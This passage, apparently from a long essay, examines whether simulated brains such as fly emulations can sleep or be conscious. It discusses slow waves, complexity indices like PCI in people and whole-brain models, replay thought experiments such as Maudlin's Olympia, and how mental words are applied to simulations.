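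An anaesthetist who sees slow brain waves replace fast ones can infer that the patient has probably stopped having experiences, but only because she already knows that the patient has them when awake. Nobody knows whether an emulation has experiences in any state, so the same change in its activity would not justify the same inference.

Slow waves are only weak evidence that an emulation is ever conscious, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose someone gives an emulation a 5% chance of being a system that is conscious when awake. She thinks 90% of such emulations would produce slow waves at some point, and so would 80% of the rest, because brain slices and neurons grown in dishes produce them so readily. Seeing slow waves should then raise her estimate from 5% to about 5.6%. But if she follows the survey and gives even a system that is conscious when awake only a 30% chance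 of experiencing anything during slow waves, the probability that this emulation is having an experience at that moment is about 1.7%. The waves therefore make it very slightly more likely that the emulation is ever conscious, but considerably less likely that it is conscious now.

It would help somewhat if the emulation switched between slow waves and waking activity. Hinard and colleagues' cultures do that too, though, and so does the two-variable population when its drive changes. Someone who wants to argue from an emulation's sleep to its waking experience has to find evidence about the waking state itself. (One candidate is the perturbational complexity index, which drops in deep sleep.)

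### Networks that learn better after a sleep phase

Several groups have added sleep-like phases to networks of spiking neurons and found them useful. In 2019 Cristiano Capone and colleagues trained a simplified model of the thalamus and cortex to recognise handwritten digits. They then removed the images and put the network into a slow oscillation, leaving its synapses free to change. Connections between neurons that had learned different examples of the same digit grew stronger, while the strongest connections from training weakened. In effect, the network moved from remembering separate examples towards grouping them, and it classified digits better afterwards.

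In 2020 Los Alamos National Laboratory suggested that artificial brains may need sleep when it publicised work by Yijing Watkins, Garrett Kenyon and colleagues. Their spiking network learned to pick out features of unlabelled images, but it became unstable after long periods of learning. The team tried feeding it various kinds of noise. Noise that swelled and faded slowly, roughly as a neuron's input does in deep sleep, worked best and made the network stable again.

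The phrase "need sleep" overstates the result. The spiking network needed something to control its activity, and slow noise did that. Kenyon said that most machine-learning researchers never encounter this problem because the artificial networks they study can use mathematical operations on the whole system to regulate overall activity.

Both results suggest that a slow rhythm can help a network that learns. Nobody can say the same of the rhythm in the two-variable population. Capone's result is closer to what many biologists think sleep does for memory. But the experimenters decided when each phase began and ended, and the networks did not get tired, become hard to rouse or make up for a missed phase, so it is accurate to call the phases "sleep-like" but not "sleep".

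### When "sleep" would be the right word for an emulation

An emulation would count as sleeping if it passed the tests that flies passed in 2000, and if its emulated neurons were responsible. It should become inactive without a timer in the surrounding software triggering the change. A touch that makes it move when active should then fail to do so, even though the simulated touch receptors fire just as much as before. A stronger touch should promptly restore normal behaviour. If the software turned down all sensory input at night, the emulation would be cut off from its world rather than hard to rouse.

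Rebound is easier to test in an emulation than in a fly, because researchers could save the emulation's complete state and run two copies from it. They would disturb one copy whenever it came to rest, and give the other the same number of equally strong disturbances while it was active. If only the first copy rested more afterwards, the cause would be the lost rest rather than the disturbances themselves. To find out whether the rest did anything, they could compare later learning in a copy that had rested normally and a copy that had been kept from resting.

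Shiu and colleagues' fly model would fail a test for sleep-like states. It is silent without input, but it is no harder to rouse after a day of silence than after a second. It also can't build up a need for sleep, because its voltages and inputs fade within a fraction of a second of it falling silent, leaving no trace of its earlier activity. *Mitochondrial origins of the pressure to sleep* traces the need for sleep in living flies to mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and the model has no equivalent of them.

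A modeller could easily add a variable that rises while the simulated fly is active, falls while it rests, and stops it moving once the variable passes some level. If the fly then passed all the tests for sleep, it would be fair to say it sleeps. But this would not be evidence that the rest of the model matched a fly's brain, because the modeller had built the sleep in. Rebound, the extra sleep that follows deprivation, would be evidence of a match if nobody had designed the model to produce it.

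## What complexity scores mean in a simulated brain

Some measures might reveal more than slow waves do about whether an emulation is awake, and the perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the best tested of these in people. Researchers stimulate the brain at one point and measure how varied and widespread its response is. Several teams have done the same to computer models of the human brain, and with some settings the models respond much as awake people do.

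### From a magnetic pulse to a number

*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced PCI for patients who do not respond to doctors. A severe brain injury can cut a patient off from both their senses and their muscles (*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*). A magnetic pulse avoids this problem because it acts directly on the cortex, and the patient doesn't have to do anything.

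*State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) describes the standard procedure:

1. Investigators send more than 150 magnetic pulses into one patch of cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's activity.
2. They average the 300 milliseconds after each pulse. Activity that has nothing to do with the pulse differs from one pulse to the next, so it mostly cancels out.
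3. From the averaged signals, they estimate the activity at each place in the cortex.
4. They write a 1 for each place and moment at which the activity is significantly different from its level before the pulse, and a 0 everywhere else. This gives a grid of zeros and ones.
5. They measure how far the grid can be compressed, and compare the result with a random grid.

The compression step uses a count that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The algorithm reads a string of digits from left to right and cuts it into phrases. Each phrase is the shortest stretch that it could not have copied from earlier in the string. (The copying may run on into the phrase itself, and the last phrase simply stops where the string does.)

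| String | Phrases | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 |

After its first two digits, the first string only repeats itself, so a single phrase covers the rest. New stretches keep appearing in the second string.

A bigger grid will have more phrases whatever is in it, and a grid that is nearly all zeros will have few. To correct for both, investigators divide the count by roughly what a random grid of the same size, with the same share of ones, would give:

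PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of phrases, L is the number of digits in the grid, and p is the share of them that are ones. The correction works only for long strings. Ten thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 still make three phrases and score about 0.004, while ten thousand coin tosses score about 1. (The two short strings would score 0.75 and 1.57, which are meaningless.)

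A low score means the response was simple, for instance because the whole cortex did the same thing at once. A score of 1 would mean the response looked random. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* places normal waking consciousness between the two, where parts of the brain affect one another but still do different things.

### What the score shows in people

In Casali and colleagues' study, vegetative patients had complexity scores between 0.19 and 0.31 and minimally conscious patients had scores between 0.32 and 0.49, according to *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*. Minimally conscious patients show slight or fleeting signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Vegetative patients open their eyes but show no such signs.

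In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto and colleagues (2016) looked for a cutoff in complexity scores, starting with 150 people who could confirm whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The team then applied it to patients, using each patient's highest score. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, an independent team repeated the test on a smaller group.

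| Patients above the cutoff | Casarotto and colleagues | Independent team |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally conscious | 36 of 38 | 11 of 12 |
| Vegetative | 9 of 43 | 4 of 11 |

The bottom row is hard to interpret because these patients can't tell anyone what they experience. They may be conscious without being able to show it, or the score may be wrong about them. The first possibility is worth taking seriously because these are human brains that used to be conscious, and the cutoff made no errors among the 150 people who could report their experiences.

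More recent work supports the score as a guide to minimal consciousness. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found that it indicated a capacity for consciousness in all their minimally conscious patients. Slow waves dominated some of these patients' ordinary brain activity, so an observer who relied on those waves would have been misled.

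Anaesthetics provide an even better test, because some unresponsive people are dreaming. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 15 volunteers became unresponsive after receiving xenon, propofol or ketamine, five to each drug. Those given xenon or propofol remembered nothing afterwards, while those given ketamine described vivid dreams. PCI fell below 0.31 under xenon and propofol but stayed above that value under ketamine. In people, then, the score correlates with reports of experience and not merely with responsiveness.

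### Whole-brain models that respond as if awake

The models that researchers have scored this way are much coarser than the fly models. They divide the human brain into regions rather than individual neurons, describe the average activity of each region with a few equations, and connect the regions according to brain scans that show the main bundles of nerve fibres.

Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) simulated 68 brain regions in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*. They varied the strength of a fatigue current, which plays the same role as fatigue in the two-variable model of slow waves. With no fatigue, the regions fired irregularly and largely independently. At 60 picoamperes, their activity rose and fell together in slow waves.

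Goldman and colleagues then raised the activity of one region at the front of the brain for 50 milliseconds, 40 times at each setting. In the wake-like state, the disturbance reached many regions and lasted. In the sleep-like state, it set off a large but simple response that stayed local. PCI fell sharply between 40 and 60 picoamperes, as it does when people fall into deep sleep.

Breyton and colleagues used a model with 84 regions and varied how strongly the regions affected one another and how much random noise each received. The regions acted mostly independently when the connections were weak and settled into a fixed pattern when the connections were strong. A pulse made little difference in either case. At an intermediate strength, a pulse could make the activity up to five times as complex as in an identical run without one.

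The size of that peak may partly result from how the researchers measured it. They applied pulses to different regions at different moments and kept the highest score. Near the peak they tried 140 moments for each of 17 regions, but elsewhere they tried only six. The highest of 2,380 scores will usually exceed the highest of 102, even if the model responds the same way in both cases.

In *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025) divided the brain more finely, into 998 regions, and followed the hospital procedure more closely. They applied 200 two-millisecond pulses to part of the right side of the brain. With the software's default settings, the response faded quickly and stayed near the stimulated regions, and PCI was 0.39. After they tuned the model, the response spread to distant regions and lasted about two and a half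 times as long, and PCI was 0.54.

None of these teams claims that its model is conscious. Goldman and colleagues refer to "wake-like" states and describe the fall in PCI as "reminiscent of" a transition from conscious to unconscious responses. Breyton and colleagues use their model to look for measures that are easier to use in hospitals, and Gaglioti and colleagues use PCI to choose settings that make a model more realistic.

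### Why the human cutoff does not carry over

If 0.31 were a general threshold for consciousness, both of Gaglioti and colleagues' models would pass, including the one whose response died away almost at once. The researchers warn against comparing the models' scores with this threshold, because PCI depends heavily on how investigators record the response and locate its source. They put more trust in the difference between the two models' scores, which resembles the difference between the scores of healthy people and those of patients with reduced consciousness.

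The other models' scores are even less comparable to the hospital scale. Breyton and colleagues scored ten seconds of activity instead of 300 milliseconds, which they call a major limitation, and they report the score as a ratio to that of a run without a pulse. Goldman and colleagues scored single runs without first averaging out the noise.

Better agreement on methods would make scores from models and patients comparable, but it would not make the cutoff valid for models. Casarotto and colleagues could set a cutoff only because 150 people told them when they had been conscious. PCI distinguishes a person's states very well, but as with slow waves, that helps only if we already know that one of the states is conscious. We have no model states known to be conscious from which to set a cutoff, so a high score may mean only that the model is in the more responsive of two unconscious states.

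Temperature works the same way. A reading of 39 °C means a person has a fever, but it is rather low for a chicken, and in a cup of tea it has nothing to do with health.

The score can rise in a system that few people would call conscious. D'Andola and colleagues (2018), whom Goldman and colleagues cite, adapted PCI for electrically stimulated slices of cortex in a dish. When they added chemicals that reduced the slices' slow alternation between firing and silence, the responses became more complex, though the slices were presumably still not awake.

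A high score can also come from a system whose parts don't interact. Suppose a thousand lamps each follow their own random list of on and off instructions, and one switch starts all the lists. Every press produces the same display, so averaging over many presses doesn't remove any of the pattern. The resulting grid would score close to 1, higher than a healthy person, although no lamp affects any other.

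This arguably breaks the rules, because in a patient the pulse reaches only one patch of cortex, so any effect elsewhere must have travelled there through the brain's own connections. That is a good reason to trust PCI in brains, and it applies to an emulation too if the experimenter disturbs only one place. But the evidence then comes from the score together with what we know about the system. Breyton and colleagues' system consists of two changing numbers for each of 84 regions, 168 in all, and a record of their recent past. Few people who knew this would think the system much more likely to be conscious on hearing that it had scored well.

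Researchers often justify PCI by appeal to IIT, but IIT doesn't support applying the score to a simulated brain either. Its proponents look for consciousness in a computer's circuits, not in the neurons it simulates, so to apply PCI consistently with their theory, they would have to disturb the chip.

### Complexity in anaesthetised flies

Flies can't report what they experience, but researchers can anaesthetise them and measure how their brain activity changes. Two studies did this with recordings from 13 flies, apparently the same 13 in both. A thin probe with a row of electrical contacts recorded activity across each fly's brain, first while the fly was awake and then while it was under isoflurane, a gas that also anaesthetises people.

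*General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures derived from neural recordings in Drosophila* (Muñoz, Leung and colleagues, 2020) measures statistical complexity, which is how much an observer has to remember about a signal's past to predict its future as well as possible. To calculate it, one groups together the signal's recent histories that give the same odds for what comes next. If the signal is in group s for a share p_s of the time, its complexity in bits is −Σ p_s log₂ p_s.

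A fair coin scores zero because every history gives the same odds for the next flip, so all histories fall into one group. A signal that alternates between 0 and 1 has two equally common groups and scores one bit. Lempel and Ziv's count ranks the coin above the alternating signal, so "complexity" has no single meaning, and a model that matches a fly on one measure may not match it on another.

Muñoz and colleagues found that isoflurane reduced the complexity of signals even from a single place in the brain. The reduction was larger when they included more of each signal's history. Isoflurane also made each signal more similar to itself played backwards.

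Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila melanogaster*, applied measures from IIT to recordings from fruit flies. Calculating these measures for the whole brain would be infeasible, so they took a few recording channels at a time and estimated how every combination of those channels constrained the others. In waking flies, these constraints formed a rich structure linking many of the channels. Isoflurane reduced this structure to isolated clusters throughout the brain. The full structure indicated whether a fly was awake better than Φ, the single number that summarises it.

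These results establish that a fly's brain activity loses structure under an anaesthetic, but not that the waking fly is conscious. A brain that controlled walking and feeding without experiencing anything could lose just as much structure when a drug disabled it.

They do give modellers a target. Here is how somebody might test an emulated fly against them:

- **Give the model some activity to measure.** Shiu and colleagues' fly model is silent without input, and a silent signal has zero complexity. PCI fails as well, because it compares the response with fluctuations before the pulse, and this model has none. The modeller would have to supply background noise or realistic sensory input.
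- **Record the model as the probe recorded the flies.** Each contact picks up the combined electrical activity of many neurons near it. The modeller should estimate that combined signal at the same places instead of analysing individual spikes.
- **Simulate the drug through its known effects.** Isoflurane strengthens inhibition by GABA, among other things. In the fly model, inhibition fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, and the modeller could lengthen this for the neurons that release GABA. The model gives neurons that release glutamate the same negative sign, so the modeller would first have to separate the two.
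- **Include controls.** One version could have shuffled wiring. Another could have no simulated drug but just enough extra inhibition of every kind to bring its firing down to the same level. If both lost complexity in the same way, the result would say little about whether the fly's wiring had been copied correctly.

The controls matter because stronger inhibition reduces activity in almost any network. The person from earlier gave a new fly model a 20% chance of matching a fly's brain and a 3.6% chance of being conscious. If 60% of matching models and 30% of non-matching ones would lose complexity under simulated isoflurane, seeing that loss should raise her estimates to about 33% and 6% respectively. A more detailed match would be stronger evidence, for example if the loss grew with longer histories by about as much as it does in living flies.

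### The case for an untuned score

Defenders of complexity scores can accept all this and still argue that a high score is evidence that a model works like a brain. They can call it good evidence if nobody tuned the model to get that score and the score falls under a simulated anaesthetic.

Gaglioti and colleagues' score of 0.54 does not qualify, because they were tuning partly for a complex response to pulses. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) come closer in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*. They started with what anaesthetics do at a synapse. Propofol makes inhibitory signals last longer, so they lengthened the decay of inhibition from 5 to 7 milliseconds. Ketamine and xenon shorten excitatory signals, so they reduced the decay of excitation from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds. They put these changes into a whole-brain model with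 68 regions and also simulated deep sleep by raising the fatigue current.

PCI was lower in all three conditions than in simulated waking, over 60 runs of each. Under simulated anaesthesia, a pulse activated only a few regions, mostly soon after it arrived. This is a modest success, since the synaptic changes came from pharmacology. But in the whole-brain simulations, Sacha and colleagues also raised the fatigue current from 5 to 30 picoamperes for both kinds of anaesthetic, so the synaptic changes alone may not have been enough.

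Ketamine is a more serious problem. The model's PCI fell when Sacha and colleagues simulated drugs like ketamine and xenon, but in Breyton and colleagues' volunteers it fell only under xenon. The model has one setting for both drugs, so it can't reproduce a difference that appears in people's brains and in their reports. (It does better on another measure. Under propofol, activity follows the brain's anatomical connections more closely than in waking, and the model reproduces this, along with its absence under ketamine.)

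An emulation that got all three drugs right without tuning would be much more impressive. This could matter a great deal for a human emulation, because nobody doubts that the original is conscious. Suppose somebody gives functionalism a 60% chance of being true and a particular human emulation a 20% chance of matching its original closely enough. The probability that the emulation is conscious on these grounds is then 12%. She then learns that its PCI falls under simulated xenon and propofol but stays high under ketamine. If half of the emulations that match closely enough would show this pattern, and only 5% of the others would, her estimate of a match should rise to about 71%, and the probability of consciousness to about 43%.

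She would do better to compare the responses themselves, because a single number leaves out nearly everything in the grid. A response that spread through the wrong regions could score exactly the same as the right one. Even a perfect match could not raise her confidence above 60%, the chance she gives functionalism. She also could not use this argument for any current whole-brain model, whatever its score. A model with one set of averages for each of 68 regions has nothing that corresponds to a person's individual neurons, so it is not a copy at the level that Chalmers thinks is probably needed.

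## Whether a replayed recording of brain activity would be conscious

A set of lamps can have a high complexity score even if each lamp follows its own list of instructions and none affects another. If each list gave the times at which one neuron had fired, the lamps could reproduce a brain's activity exactly. Anyone who thinks the right activity is enough for consciousness has to decide whether the lamps would have the brain's experiences.

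In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) ask the same question about a person's own neurons, to avoid the objection that lamps are the wrong material. They adapted the case from "The Story of a Brain" by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff.

### Playing a brain back to itself

A woman looks at a green light and presses a button when she sees it. Meanwhile, investigators record every spike of every neuron in her brain. They then do three things:

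1. They put an electrode in each neuron, which forces the neuron's voltage to follow the recording and overrides every other influence on it. During the recording, one neuron's spike made a second neuron fire. Now both fire at the same times as before, but only because the electrodes make them. The woman's finger presses the button again.
2. They block all the synapses in her brain, so no neuron there can pass a signal to another. The electrodes keep every neuron firing on schedule, and her finger still presses the button.
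3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive, and move it away from the rest of her brain while the replay continues. Repeating the cuts eventually leaves single neurons scattered about, each firing on time.

If spikes are enough for consciousness, the woman sees green at every stage, even after her neurons are scattered. People who find that absurd have to say at which stage she stopped seeing it. If they choose the second or third, they need to explain why blocking synapses or moving tissue matters when it changes no spikes and the neurons had already stopped affecting one another. If they choose the first, they give up the claim that activity is enough, because every neuron is firing just as it did when she saw the light. Adding calcium levels or the release of chemical signals to the recording doesn't solve the problem, since the investigators could in principle replay those too.

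Some people seem committed to saying that she sees green throughout. Mitelut conjectures that conscious states don't depend on the causal path that leads to them. According to Wright, Eon claims that reproducing every firing in a human brain would reproduce the person's feelings, and this also implies that she sees green throughout.

The replay probably couldn't settle whether consciousness requires neurons to affect one another, though Gidon and colleagues call it a "plausible and decisive strategy" for finding out. The button press isn't evidence that she experienced anything, because the electrodes cause it. Asking her afterwards wouldn't help much either. During the first stage, her synapses still receive the recorded spikes, so they would probably change much as they did originally, and she might remember a green light whether or not she experienced one during the replay.

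Similar doubts could arise in medicine. Electrodes in the visual cortex already give some blind people visual experiences. If consciousness requires neurons to affect one another, adding more electrodes would eventually reduce what a patient sees instead of sharpening it. The patient might not report the loss, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals.

### An animated image and a three-neuron network

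The neuroscientist Shawn Mikula has described a replay that needs no living tissue. It starts with a recording of whether each of a hundred billion neurons fires in each millisecond of one second. Each millisecond becomes an image about 333,000 pixels on a side, with one pixel per neuron, and the thousand images play as a looping animated GIF. Mikula finds it absurd that the GIF would have human consciousness. He thinks consciousness depends on a physical causal structure that brains have and ordinary computers lack.

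The GIF example is a good reason to deny that a pattern of activity is enough for consciousness, but it does not count against emulations in general. Deleting a pixel from one frame of the GIF leaves the next frame unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in an emulation can change what other neurons do next. A video of someone playing a computer game differs from the game itself in the same way.

A network of three neurons, X, Y and Z, shows the difference between a live run and a playback. X fires if Z fired one step earlier, Y fires if X did, and Z fires if exactly one of X and Y did. The live version applies these rules at every step, while the playback reads each step from a recording of a live run. In the last two columns, an experimenter stops Y from firing at step 1.

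| Step | Live | Playback | Live, with Y silenced at step 1 | Playback, with Y silenced at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X | X | X | X |
| 1 | Y, Z | Y, Z | Z | Z |
| 2 | X, Z | X, Z | X | X, Z |
| 3 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Y | X, Y | X, Z | X, Y |

Without a disturbance, the spikes are identical in the live network and the playback. A disturbance changes the live network's later activity but not the playback's.

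### Why functionalists care about what did not happen

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains why a functionalist can refuse to count the playback as a run of the network. He was answering Hilary Putnam, who had argued that even a rock carries out every program of a certain simple kind. A rock's exact physical state is always changing, so Putnam could label its states in the odd minutes A and its states in the even minutes B, and claim that the rock had run a program that alternates between A and B for seven minutes.

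Chalmers replies that this matches only the sequence of states in one run. To carry out a program, a system must also be able to make the right transitions if it were in other states or received other inputs. He remarks that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

A clock attached to a dial could still meet this condition for any program without inputs, so Chalmers adds a requirement about structure. The program's state must have many parts, each held in a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the right way. A person who is blind, deaf and paralysed still qualifies, because their neurons would respond if something stimulated them. The playback of X, Y and Z fails the requirement because changing Y never changes Z.

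Bishop (2002) rejects this defence in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He argues that over a limited period every open physical system reproduces the trace of a given program running on a given input, and concludes that nobody can explain experience functionally. The toy network shows why unused possibilities might seem irrelevant. A table with a row for each of the network's eight possible states could replace its rules and respond correctly to every disturbance. Deleting the rows that a particular run doesn't use, one at a time, would leave that run unchanged, so it is odd to suppose that any experience would fade as the rows disappeared. This resembles Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with chips, but he kept the organisation fixed, and here each deletion changes it. He can therefore consistently say that experience is lost, though he still has to explain why unused rows should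 matter.

### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin had already argued in more detail, in *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), that unused possibilities are not important. He imagines a clockwork machine called Klara that runs a program that produces a toothache. Klara stores its data in water troughs, each full or empty.

Maudlin then designs a second machine, Olympia, to repeat one of Klara's runs. An arm travels along a row of troughs, filling or emptying each as Klara did. The arm alone is a playback, since it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. So Maudlin adds a float to each trough and a chain from each float to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy's gears still. If a trough's contents differed from those in the original run, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm.

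Olympia now responds correctly to any data and therefore runs the program. But when the data are the same as in the original run, the floats don't move, the copies of Klara do nothing, and only the arm does any work. Maudlin then hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without letting it touch them. The metal would jam the gears if they started to turn, so Olympia no longer runs the program. A purely computational theory implies that the toothache should disappear, even though the metal doesn't affect anything that happens.

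An ordinary fly emulation raises the same problem. When Shiu and colleagues activated their model's sugar-sensing neurons, nearly 127,000 other neurons stayed silent. Deleting the silent neurons would leave every spike in that run unchanged, but it would destroy most of the model's organisation. If the full model experienced sweetness, would the reduced model experience it too? *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* reports a reason from the philosopher Colin Klein to think that the silent neurons don't matter. Anaesthetics presumably remove consciousness by stopping activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that wouldn't have fired anyway.

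Critics of Maudlin have tried to save the computational theory. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that he misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that idle machinery isn't part of a system's present causal structure merely because an observer can describe what it would have done. This condition excludes both a playback, which wouldn't respond correctly to other inputs, and Olympia, which would do so only because of its idle parts.

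Maudlin's conclusion is similar. He thinks a silicon brain might be conscious, but he wants the physical activity itself to support the responses the brain would give to other inputs. This seems to be the best answer for a functionalist, because it rules out consciousness in a GIF or a clockwork Olympia but not in a working emulation. However, it leaves the status of the silent neurons unclear, since they are connected to the active ones but contribute nothing to the run.

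### A device that only watches

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, use the replay to argue against the view that consciousness arises from computation. They simulated a visual system with five neurons, each receiving signals from three others. Green light switched on two inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on one input and made only one neuron fire.

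A device replays a recording of five neurons' response to green light. It constantly compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only to correct a difference. Under red light, the device supplies the missing input, and all five neurons fire as if the light were green. Under green light, it injects no current, because the neurons' activity already matches the recording.

When the device is on and the light is green, the neurons affect one another exactly as they would without the device. But the network can no longer respond differently to red, so it no longer performs the same computation. Anyone who thinks the original computation produces an experience of green must apparently accept that the device changes or removes the experience without affecting the neurons.

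A functionalist could accept that result. She could regard the network with the device as a different system, just as a car with locked steering is a different machine from a normal car even on a straight road. Or she could say that the experience survives because the device never intervenes. The second answer is easier to believe, but it means she can't define the computation solely by what the whole arrangement would do with other inputs. She has to specify which parts produce the present activity and what those parts would do if left alone.

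### How the theories answer

| View | Replay in living neurons | Live emulation on an ordinary computer | Playback on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right activity is enough | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Functionalism | Not the original experience, and perhaps none | Conscious if the copy is accurate enough | Not conscious |
| IIT | Not conscious | Little or no experience | Little or no experience |
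| Biological naturalism | Undecided | Not conscious | Not conscious |

In 2022 Gidon and colleagues thought that a functionalist theory such as global workspace theory could allow consciousness during the replay, because the electrodes could reproduce the pattern of ignition. In their 2025 paper, they treated functionalists as committed to the view that what would have happened otherwise matters. The later reading is fairer to functionalists. Maudlin had already noted that Zuboff's original story poses no problem for a computational theory, because once the links between neurons are cut, the second neuron would have fired even if the first had stayed silent.

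As with a silent cortex, Φ in IIT depends on whether the neurons could affect one another, so even a fully active brain loses its Φ when electrodes set every voltage. For the same reason, the watching device would reduce Φ even while it injected no current. *Does neural computation feel like something?* calls this result counterintuitive but not a formal problem for IIT, which is about what a system is rather than what it is doing. On an ordinary computer, the difference between a live run and a playback matters much less, because IIT's proponents would examine the circuits in both cases.

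Biological naturalists can reject consciousness in both computer runs without deciding whether the replay in living tissue would be conscious. If the causal powers Searle attributes to the brain lie in the way a spike travels along a nerve fibre, for example, the replay would preserve them. His comparison with digestion also fails here, because a real stomach forced to repeat its recorded contractions and release the same enzymes would digest food.

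### Pausing, slowing and stepping

The same reasoning applies to a paused emulation. Its stored state and rules survive the pause, so it would still respond correctly to a disturbance once it resumed. A functionalist can say that experience stops during the pause and continues when the program does. A GIF has no rules for responding to a disturbance, whether it is playing or paused.

Slowing an emulation also leaves its organisation intact. Maudlin imagines a computer that performs one cycle every thousand years and spends the other 999 in pieces, with its parts widely scattered. He finds it exceedingly odd that such a machine could support a conscious episode lasting billions of years, but he sees no way to turn the oddness into an argument. With time steps of 0.1 ms, a fly emulation needs 10,000 steps for one simulated second. An operator who advanced it by one step a minute would take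 about a week, and on a functionalist view the emulation would have one second's worth of whatever experience it has. (The simulated world would have to slow down too. An emulated fly connected to a live camera would receive different inputs if only its brain slowed down.)

An emulation that an operator advances one step at a time is live if the program calculates each new state from the last. If the program instead loads each state from a file, it is replaying a recording, even though the screen shows the same spikes. Restarting an emulation from a saved state and letting it calculate the rest is a new live run, even if it repeats the old one exactly.

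Under IIT, the answer again depends on the hardware. The components of a purpose-built machine could still contribute to Φ during a pause if they stayed able to respond, but presumably not if the pause disabled them.

### Telling a working emulation from a playback

A video of an emulation's activity, or even a complete log of its spikes, could come from either a live run or a playback. Any criterion that uses activity as evidence of consciousness therefore has to include a test of how the system responds to intervention, unless its defender is willing to call a playback conscious. The unfolding argument does not remove this need, because it concerns systems that respond alike, and a simple playback doesn't respond at all.

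The person who put the probability of consciousness at about 16% for a well-matched fly emulation did so on functionalist grounds. If she has seen only a log and thinks it is as likely to have come from a playback as from a live emulation, her estimate should be about 8%. Watching for longer won't raise it, but seeing the system respond correctly to a disturbance its builders couldn't have anticipated should bring it back to nearly 16%.

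The disturbance must be one that would change the live system's activity. Silencing a neuron that was already silent would change nothing in either the live system or a replay. An investigator could instead stimulate two neurons chosen at random and compare the results with what the wiring and equations predict, discarding pairs that should have no effect on other neurons. A model with 127,400 neurons has about 8.1 billion such pairs, so a dishonest builder who had stored recordings for a million of them would have roughly a one in 8,000 chance of having the right one. The builder also could not store a response for every possible state, because the table would need about 10³⁸³⁵¹ rows even if each neuron were counted only as firing or silent.

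Shiu and colleagues' model passes a simple version of this test, because deleting the output of certain neurons reduces the firing of the feeding motor neuron. Outsiders cannot get comparable evidence from a video of a virtual fly playing a game. They would need to run the underlying model themselves and choose which neurons to disturb.

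## Describing simulated activity in mental words

Most people first hear of an emulation from a headline or video caption, where they usually read that a fly is playing, learning or suffering. Scientists and philosophers have objected to such wording for decades, mostly for reasons that don't depend on any theory of consciousness.

### Names that assume success

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, an essay about bad habits in AI research. One habit was using "wishful mnemonics", which meant naming part of a program after the ability its author hoped it had. A programmer who labels his main loop UNDERSTAND has not shown that it understands anything, but he and his readers may begin to assume that it does. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that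 it did some part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver, an early puzzle-solving program, would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The renaming test works well on emulations. Unlike a label such as MN9, "punishment signal" implies that the signal does what punishment does. In Minnick and colleagues' learning experiment, the signal had this name in both versions of the network, but it acted as punishment only in the damped version, where the simulated flies learned to link it with an odour. If the signal had been called G0034 in both versions, readers would have had to look at the results to know which one deserved to be called a punishment signal.

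### Whether a brain can decide

In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection, to sentences such as "the brain decides". They argue that whole animals decide, believe and feel pain, and that saying a part of the animal does so is like saying that an aeroplane's engine flies. They call this mistake the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). Following Wittgenstein, they hold that our grounds for using these words are in how a creature behaves. An animal in pain limps or cries out, and a brain can do neither. They therefore think "the brain decides" is meaningless rather than false.

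Pixel Magazine's *Mapearam o cérebro de uma mosca. Alguém o pôs a jogar Doom* (2026) describes a simulated fly brain deciding by itself how to play a computer game. Bennett and Hacker would reject that description even of a living brain, because it says that the brain decides rather than the whole animal. This objection doesn't rule out saying that a whole simulated fly decides. If an emulation with a body guarded an injured leg as a living fly might, Bennett and Hacker would have to consider whether it resembled a living animal closely enough for the word "pain" to apply.

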